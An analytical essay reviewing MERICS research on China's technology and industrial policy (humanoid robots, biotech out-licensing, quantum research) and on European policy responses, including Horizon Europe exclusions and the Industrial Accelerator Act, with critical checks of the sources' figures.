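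Cost is another obstacle. An average Chinese humanoid sells for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. A Chinese brokerage estimates that one becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan, or two years of a worker's wages at 80,000 a year. This calculation seems to assume that the robot does a worker's whole job. If it does half, and works no longer hours, the price would have to fall to about 80,000 yuan. Unitree already sells a small model for just under 100,000 yuan, but getting cheap robots to do useful work is harder than building them.

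Still, the report is less pessimistic than Groenewegen-Lau's joke. Around 150 Chinese companies make humanoids, and many are losing money in a price war. The electric vehicle industry went through a similar phase, with many subsidized firms making cheap products before some became very good. The Strategist's *China’s plan to scale its way to AI dominance*, from an Australian think tank, also cites batteries and solar panels as successes that Beijing hopes to repeat in AI. The best argument against the DeepSeek comment is probably that a wasteful system can still produce world-leading companies if it pays for enough attempts. In his own work on whole-of-nation innovation, Groenewegen-Lau accepts that China excels at scaling up proven products. It isn't yet clear, though, that humanoids are a proven product.

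### Why Chinese drug makers sell early

The Chinese state has funded biotechnology generously for two decades, and the research is excellent. Brown and Groenewegen-Lau (2025), in *Lab Leader, Market Ascender*, estimate public research funding at more than 20 billion yuan in 2023. China produced 61 percent of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology that year. Yet it made up only 4.8 percent of the global biotechnology market in 2024, against 35 percent for the United States and 31 percent for Europe. This gap between research and industry is familiar, but in biotechnology the government causes part of it by holding down product prices.

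China's public health insurers negotiate hard on drug prices because the population is large and aging. Prices of new drugs added to the insurance list between 2019 and 2024 fell by an average of 50 to 65 percent. Companies then earn too little at home to pay for expensive research, and investors lose interest. Private funding for Chinese biotechnology fell to about $4.2 billion in 2024, 28 percent of its 2021 peak, according to Groenewegen-Lau's testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *How China's Biotech Is Changing Global Ecosystems* (2025). An industry insider told Caixin that he or she wanted a market instead of subsidies.

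The solution is out-licensing, which means selling another company the right to develop and market a drug, usually for an upfront fee and later payments. Chinese firms can take a drug through the early stages cheaply because Phase I trials, the first tests in humans, cost about a third of what they do in the United States, and hospitals recruit patients within weeks. Later trials are much larger and span many countries. A license brings in cash at that point without the founders giving up shares. Western companies are keen to buy because patents worth 250 billion dollars will soon expire. In 2024, 71 percent of licenses covered drugs still in Phase I or not yet tested in humans.

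The total value of these deals was 41.5 billion dollars in 2024, up 66 percent from 2023. Such totals normally include later payments that depend on a drug's progress. Upfront payments were just over 2.5 billion dollars in the year to November, according to the April report. That is probably about a sixteenth of the total, though the two figures come from different databases. It is still more than half the amount the sector raised from private investors.

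Few of the drugs are radically new. A survey cited in the testimony classed 10.5 percent of the products China licensed out as first-in-class, meaning the first to work in a particular way. The rest refined known approaches. Groenewegen-Lau describes the mix as one part frontier science to four parts "fast follower," but the survey figures he cites give a ratio of about one to 8.5.

The state helped these companies by funding research and giving up some control. From 2015, regulators streamlined drug approvals and accepted more foreign trial data. In 2017, China joined the international body that harmonizes drug testing rules. This made Chinese trial results useful to foreign buyers.

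China was more protectionist in genetic sequencing. The Chinese manufacturer MGI held 47 percent of its home market in 2024, and in February 2025 Beijing banned MGI's American rival Illumina from exporting sequencers to China. Brown and Groenewegen-Lau note that Illumina still had about 90 percent of the American and European markets. In these two cases, opening up helped Chinese companies abroad more than protection did.

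### The advice to Washington

The commission wanted to know how much the United States depends on all this. Groenewegen-Lau warned that Beijing could restrict exports of medicines or their ingredients, and that American companies could lose skills as Chinese partners take over trials and production. His recommendations include:

- tax credits for American biomanufacturing plants
- guaranteed domestic capacity for antibiotics at risk of shortage
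- a rolling inventory of drug ingredients for which China supplies more than half of US imports
- a list of dangerous dependencies, updated every six months
- a 48-hour simulation, every two years, of a complete halt in Chinese ingredient exports
- loan guarantees, with the EU, Canada and Australia, for new contract manufacturers
- visas to attract and keep scientists

He describes these measures as "insulation" and says they are not meant to cut scientific ties. Most of them fit that description, but a further proposal may not. It would bar federal contracts with firms subject to China's rules on human genetic material, which could affect Western companies that run trials there. He also warns that drug development would slow worldwide without China's cheap research and manufacturing, yet ends his testimony by calling for the United States to shrink China's price advantage.

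Groenewegen-Lau told the commission that 79 percent of American companies keep biological starting materials for at least one program in China and would need two to eight years to build capacity elsewhere. His footnote leads to a news report about a May 2024 survey. The April report's more modest description of that survey, that 79 percent of 124 US biotech firms worked with Chinese contract manufacturers, is the better one to use.

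### What has happened since

According to figures from China's drug regulator that Lee cites in *The next tech war?*, Chinese companies signed a record $60 billion in cross-border licenses in the first quarter of 2026. That is more than the total for all of 2024, although the two figures come from different sources and may not count the same things. The total also depends heavily on a few very large deals. The British drug company AstraZeneca had signed agreements worth $18.5 billion with a single Chinese partner, CSPC Pharmaceuticals, by early March.

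In MERICS's *AstraZeneca’s R&D bet makes China a pharma innovation hub* (March 2026), Groenewegen-Lau discussed the company's January announcement that it would invest 15 billion dollars in Chinese research and production through 2030, including 2.5 billion already announced for Beijing. AstraZeneca plans to employ 20,000 people in China, more than in the United States or Britain, though China accounts for only about 12 percent of its sales. He concluded that American and European policies "are not (yet) having the intended impact." The "yet" is important because Congress had passed the BIOSECURE Act, which limits the role of Chinese firms in American biotechnology, only a month before AstraZeneca's announcement, and the EU's Biotech Act was still a draft.

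The weaknesses he and Brown identified have also persisted. They doubted that Beijing would overhaul its pricing system, and a year later The Star's *Global drug makers face pricing pressure as China targets affordable healthcare* (2026) reported that global drug companies were still warning of price pressure. AstraZeneca's finance chief, Aradhana Sarin, told Rao (2026), in *China’s up-and-coming pharma giants*, that no major Chinese drug company could yet run the simultaneous global trials needed to sell a drug worldwide. She thought they were about a decade away from challenging companies like AstraZeneca. Sarin is not a neutral judge, because her company buys drugs from these firms, but their heavy reliance on licensing supports her assessment.

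### Are these the right measures?

In *The Wrong Lens*, Senz and Zhu (2026) object to the way Europeans usually assess Chinese biotechnology. They argue that counting what Europe values, such as trials, patents and capital, turns China into a benchmark without explaining how its system works. They mainly criticise the European Commission, but the April report relies on many of the same indicators. Its trial counts illustrate the problem, because it states that China was involved in 29 percent of new clinical trials in 2023 and had 18 percent of commercial drug trials, figures that may both be correct but give quite different impressions.

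Other parts of Senz and Zhu's criticism apply less well to Brown and Groenewegen-Lau. Senz and Zhu complain that Europeans look only at medicines, but Brown and Groenewegen-Lau also cover industrial biotechnology and sequencing. Both pairs stress how much Chinese and Western companies need each other.

They differ more on why China produces so many similar drugs. Groenewegen-Lau emphasizes scarce capital and low prices. Senz and Zhu, drawing on Chinese industry insiders and regulators, blame "involution," a Chinese term for competition in which too many firms chase the same opportunity and drive down one another's profits. Both explanations could be true, since a crowded field also makes capital scarce. Better prices and more patient investors should lead to more original drugs if Groenewegen-Lau is right, but if Senz and Zhu are right, new money could simply pay for more copies of the same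 idea. In his testimony, Groenewegen-Lau suggested tracking the share of first-in-class drug applications and American "breakthrough" designations that go to drugs from China each year, which would help to tell the two explanations apart.

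## What should European governments and companies do?

AstraZeneca's investment in China may suit the company and still leave Europe with less research. Much of Groenewegen-Lau's advice to Europe deals with conflicts of this kind. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter (2025), in *The trade-offs of innovating in China in times of global technology rivalry*, argue that Beijing's treatment of a foreign company depends on how strategic its technology is and how far it leads its Chinese rivals. They name three classes after parts of an aircraft:

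- Business class is for companies with strategic technology that China can't yet match. Officials may offer them full ownership of their Chinese business, land, subsidies, tax breaks, support in patent disputes and help with housing and schools for their staff.
- Economy class is for companies with less strategic technology. Beijing has no strong feelings about them but likes the jobs and tax revenue.
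- The cargo hold is for companies with strategic technology that Chinese rivals can now supply. Officials leave them to wither or push them out.

Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, belong in the "business class" category because China needs them to make advanced chips and its own manufacturers are far behind. But foreign companies can't always accept the invitation, because export controls cover a growing share of chip technology. Some companies also prefer to export from Europe so that their know-how stays there.

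European telecoms equipment companies once had a similar advantage, and moved a good deal of technology and research to China. Once Chinese companies caught up, Beijing found ways to shift the market to them, which gave them the revenue and scale to compete abroad. Beijing may shift a market before the Chinese product is as good as the foreign one, as long as it is good enough.

A company that loses its lead in this way falls below economy class. Its technology is as strategic as before, so Beijing still cares who supplies it, and every sale the company makes now takes revenue from a Chinese competitor that Beijing wants to build up.

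Combustion cars are different because Beijing never considered them so strategic. Foreign companies in less strategic sectors are somewhat safer from officials, but they can still lose to Chinese competitors. European carmakers earned large profits in China for decades, even though they had to work with a Chinese partner. Officials had little reason to drive them out, but they lost ground when Chinese companies, with heavy state support, took the lead in electric vehicles.

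Cars also expose a weakness in the model. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter write that a technology rarely becomes more or less strategic, yet they expect cars to become more strategic as batteries and connected driving systems become more important. A carmaker could apparently move from the model's economy class to its cargo hold. They also list electric vehicles among the industries in which Beijing successfully moved market share to Chinese companies.

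### The localization dilemma

Many companies respond to these pressures by localizing, which means moving production, suppliers, staff, data or research into China to serve the Chinese market. Research in China helps a company compete there, but it also makes it easier for Chinese rivals to learn what the company knows, as Gunter and Groenewegen-Lau described in *China's innovation system and the localization dilemma*, an April 2023 joint report by MERICS and the European Chamber of Commerce in China. Some of this learning happens through ordinary business. A European manufacturer that helps a Chinese supplier meet global quality standards is also training a company that may sell to its competitors.

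By 2025 many companies were separating their Chinese operations from the rest of the business so that both could continue if governments cut off trade. Separation works better for research than for supply chains, because engineers in Shanghai can keep using what headquarters has already taught them, while a production line may stop if a component can't cross the border.

Europe gains less from such a company. Businesses long argued that growth in China supported research and engineering jobs at home, which was plausible while their Chinese factories needed European parts and expertise. A self-sufficient subsidiary needs much less of either. Government officials asked MERICS what good this did European citizens. One benefit may be that profits from China still pay for research in Europe, but Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter give no figures for this.

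Two surveys from 2024 suggest that both trends are common. Asia Growth Partners surveyed multinationals, not necessarily European ones, and found that 61 percent of respondents were investing more in innovation programs in China and 24 percent were investing less. In the European Chamber's Business Confidence Survey, 41 percent reported some form of decoupling between their Chinese operations and headquarters over the previous two years, which could mean anything from a separate computer system to an almost independent company.

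In the Asia Growth Partners survey, 95 percent of companies felt high pressure from local competitors on price, but only 11 percent did on quality. Most evidently thought their products were still better, though managers may be slow to notice when that changes.

### What this evidence can prove

The 2025 report completes a three-part project that the German research ministry funded. For the first two parts, MERICS surveyed and interviewed members of the European Chamber. The third draws on a two-day conference in Berlin in December 2024 with people from companies, industry associations, universities and think tanks. The charts that sort technologies into the three classes came partly from brainstorming.

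These are good ways to find out what managers are planning and what worries them. They can't show whether companies that do research in China lose more technology than companies that stay away, because that would require comparing the two groups. A survey of chamber members also tends to miss companies that have already left China.

The model is hard to test. Outsiders usually can't tell when Beijing will decide that a Chinese product is good enough, so it is easier to explain a company's fate afterwards than to predict it. A better test would be to record how officials treat a group of foreign companies today and check again as their Chinese rivals catch up. Companies can still use the model as a warning that a generous offer from a Chinese city may not last.

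### What they recommend

Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter think European governments have been too slow and should take "good enough" measures now instead of waiting for perfect ones. They want simpler regulation, lower energy costs and industrial policy for the sectors that matter most, and they want governments to consider export controls on specific technologies. They think policymakers waste time arguing about whether to free markets or support industry when Europe needs some of both.

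Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter give companies more concrete advice. Many headquarters rely on local staff for their China expertise, and those staff may make decisions that hurt the company elsewhere. The two analysts recommend sending more employees, both junior and senior, to China and bringing promising Chinese colleagues to headquarters. When companies complained to them that their best Chinese staff often left for competitors, the analysts wondered how many senior people in those China teams had ever been promoted to headquarters.

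They also raise the possibility of a "grand bargain" in which governments would deregulate and support strategic industries, and companies would think less like multinationals and more like European companies when dealing with China. This seems hard to enforce, because deregulation helps every company, including those that later move their best research to China. Governments could attach conditions to subsidies, but the proposal doesn't include any.

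Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter also don't say which industries Europe should protect. They call the choice "difficult but essential", and their case studies imply some priorities. They want more support for chip companies that keep their technology out of China, because these companies give up sales while Europe becomes more secure. They are more open to Chinese investment in the car industry, and would prefer Chinese battery technology in European factories to imported batteries. But Beijing has restricted or considered restricting exports of key battery technologies. It has also advised Chinese carmakers against investing in EU countries that voted for tariffs on their electric vehicles.

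The report also doesn't say how much it would cost to compensate chip companies for lost sales, or whether taxpayers or customers should pay.

### Should Europe stop quantum research with China?

Groenewegen-Lau's advice on quantum technology is much more definite. Quantum computers could do some calculations that ordinary computers can't, and quantum communication can reveal whether someone has intercepted a message. Both have military uses. In *Europe must end its quantum technology research with China* (2024), Groenewegen-Lau called on Europe to exclude Chinese partners from publicly funded quantum projects and to require export permits for critical components. The United States had just blacklisted the major Chinese quantum organizations, and some European researchers were still working with them. He compared the field to nuclear science, where Europeans work with Chinese partners on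 only a few projects in experimental physics.

He and Hmaidi give more evidence in a MERICS report on quantum technology from December 2024. The physicist Pan Jianwei earned his doctorate in Vienna, did further research in Heidelberg and returned to China in 2008. He became the central figure in a state-led effort that has produced two quantum satellites and a 12,000-kilometer communication network. The company that supplies the network's core equipment has defense contractors among its clients and partners.

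This is strong evidence that European research helped China, but much weaker evidence that excluding Chinese partners now would slow China down, because China has published more quantum papers than any other country since 2022.

Two of the report's claims need caution. Its summary puts Chinese government spending at about 15 billion dollars and European pledges at 12 billion. In the main text, Hmaidi and Groenewegen-Lau write that they couldn't verify a McKinsey estimate of 150 billion, which is almost certainly a slip for 15 billion. If so, the summary relies on the estimate they couldn't verify, and China may not be outspending Europe by much, if at all. The second claim is about encryption. Chinese researchers used a Canadian quantum computer to attack ciphers that are similar in structure to AES, a widely used encryption standard, but much simpler. The report wrongly says they broke key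 components of AES itself.

The report is more convincing on export controls. Many quantum computers need a dilution refrigerator, which cools them to almost absolute zero. Finnish, British and American companies held 70 percent of the world market. After Britain refused a license for equipment from Oxford Instruments, a Beijing institute bought three refrigerators from the Finnish company Bluefors in 2022 for 18 million yuan. The United States issued its own restrictions only in September 2024, after five years of rumors.

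By then, a Chinese manufacturer had announced factory production of a model with 450 microwatts of cooling power. British, Canadian and American rules require a license above 600 microwatts, and Chinese engineers were already working on a 1,000-microwatt machine. Controls may still delay the most powerful Chinese systems, but Britain's refusal had mainly helped a Finnish competitor.

### The case for staying open

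MERICS heard objections to strict rules at a roundtable with about 20 Europe-based quantum researchers in summer 2024. Many wanted Europe to act, but others warned that rash restrictions by non-specialists would slow basic research and useful civilian technologies. The December report partly reflects this concern. Hmaidi and Groenewegen-Lau still oppose developing quantum computers and communication with authoritarian countries, but they recommend science diplomacy and point out that physicists cooperated across the Cold War divide. They also put more weight on helping European companies grow, for example by making it easier for companies with start-up funding from one European country to raise capital in another.

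GPPi (2025), a Berlin think tank, sees the United States and China in the lead in quantum technology but notes that Europe has excellent research and makes critical components. CEPS (2026) argues that the EU can stay relevant only by working with countries such as Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India, despite legitimate security concerns. The EU could be open to these partners and still exclude China.

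Cooperation with China was shrinking even without a general ban. According to MERICS's *Quantum*, fewer than 10 percent of quantum papers from EU countries had a Chinese co-author in 2023, after several years of growth up to 2020. A ban would therefore harm European science less than it once would have, but there would also be less cooperation for it to prevent.

In *Europe's research dilemma* (2026), Junusova and Hmaidi instead recommend examining research with both civilian and military uses project by project. Most Chinese research organizations have some tie to the military or security services, so a check on the partner alone can't separate harmless from dangerous work. Their example is satellites that observe the earth, which can find sources of greenhouse gases but also track ships and vehicles. Checking every project is expensive for universities, and it makes more sense for a broad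 field like climate research than for quantum computing, where the military interest is clear from the start.

### What has the EU done?

In February 2026 the European Commission excluded Chinese research organizations from direct funding under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program, according to Junusova and Hmaidi. The Next Web (2026) reported that month that these organizations can still join projects as associated partners, typically with their own money. Caixin Global (2026) dates the announcement to April 3 and describes an exclusion from core areas, including quantum technology, AI, semiconductors and biotechnology. The rules are probably stricter in those areas than elsewhere. Where Chinese institutes can still take part at their own expense, the funding ban saves the EU money but does little to prevent the technology leakage that worried Groenewegen-Lau.

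Horizon Europe also provides a small part of public research funding. Its budget is about 94 billion euros over seven years, or roughly 13 billion a year, while national governments in the EU budgeted 128 billion for research and development in 2024. Member states backed EU recommendations on research security that year, but most have not made them legally binding.

The new rules resemble Groenewegen-Lau's proposal, but that doesn't mean he influenced them. CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, describes the draft restrictions as the result of a steady process and notes that the EU had already limited Chinese participation in some sensitive areas in 2023 and 2024.

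The same goes for the EU's quantum strategy of July 2025. The strategy aims to make Europe a world leader alongside the United States and China by 2030, according to Ifri (2026), a French research institute. Hmaidi and Groenewegen-Lau had called for a union-wide effort seven months earlier, but so had Mario Draghi in his report on European competitiveness, which they quote.

Export controls have also become more consistent. By late 2024, several European countries had introduced their own permit requirements for quantum equipment, but their lists differed. In September 2025 the Commission added quantum computers and certain cryogenic cooling systems to the EU's common list of goods with military uses. Such lists don't stop Chinese companies from coming to Europe, though. In October 2025 a Shanghai investment firm signed an agreement with Origin Quantum, which is on the American blacklist,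 for a joint computing center in Málaga.

The Industrial Accelerator Act, which the Commission proposed on March 4, 2026, comes closer to naming industries. Verellen explains in *How European Is 'European'?* that the act aims to raise manufacturing from 14.3 percent of EU GDP in 2024 to 20 percent by 2035. Public buyers and support programs would favor European products in sectors such as steel, cement, aluminum, cars and clean technology. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Made in EU rules cover concrete and cars, not software* that the minimum European share starts at 5 percent for concrete and 25 percent for aluminum, and that the rules leave out engineering software and cloud hosting. The MERICS case studies imply different priorities, although the EU supports chips under a separate law.

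The Act also partly determines who pays. Voet (2026), in *The Industrial Accelerator Act Is Too Weak, Not Too Protectionist*, estimates that European-made solar power costs 14.5 percent more over its lifetime. Taxpayers bear most of that extra cost when a public authority is the buyer. Voet, a trade unionist, thinks the jobs, tax revenue and security of supply are worth it, and complains that the Act covers only 15 percent of manufacturing. He is replying to the Brussels think tank Bruegel, which would drop the 20 percent target and the European-content rules and be more relaxed about Chinese investment.

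In mid-November 2026 the EU institutions were still divided over which foreign products should count as European. The Commission would include products from countries that have a free trade agreement with the EU. In *What place for trade partners in the EU's Industrial Accelerator Act?*, Medinilla and Gomà want the rules to leave developing countries room to build their own industries.

### Other European answers

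Much of the European debate in 2026 has been about a "China shock 2.0," in which cheap Chinese exports threaten advanced manufacturing as they once threatened toys and textiles. Five EU member states called for stricter protection in May, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Braces for China Shock 2.0*. Chatham House's *‘China shock 2.0’ and Europe’s industrial future* (2026) starts from China's ability to make high-technology products cheaply and in large volumes, and considers how the EU and Britain can stay competitive. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter start instead from the choices of European companies inside China.

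The Centre for European Reform's *China shock 2.0* attributes German manufacturers' losses partly to better Chinese technology and partly to weak spending by Chinese households, which leaves Chinese factories dependent on foreign customers. If weak spending is a large part of the problem, keeping European technology from China will not be enough, because a company with a better machine can still lose to a competitor selling a much cheaper one. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter also warn about overcapacity and falling profits, but export controls and staff exchanges would do little about either.

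Before EU leaders met in October, the Kiel Institute's *China Shock 2.0* argued that Europe was adding trade measures without first deciding what it wanted to achieve. The criticism also applies to MERICS's advice. Governments can't easily judge whether a measure is "good enough" until they decide which industries they want to keep.
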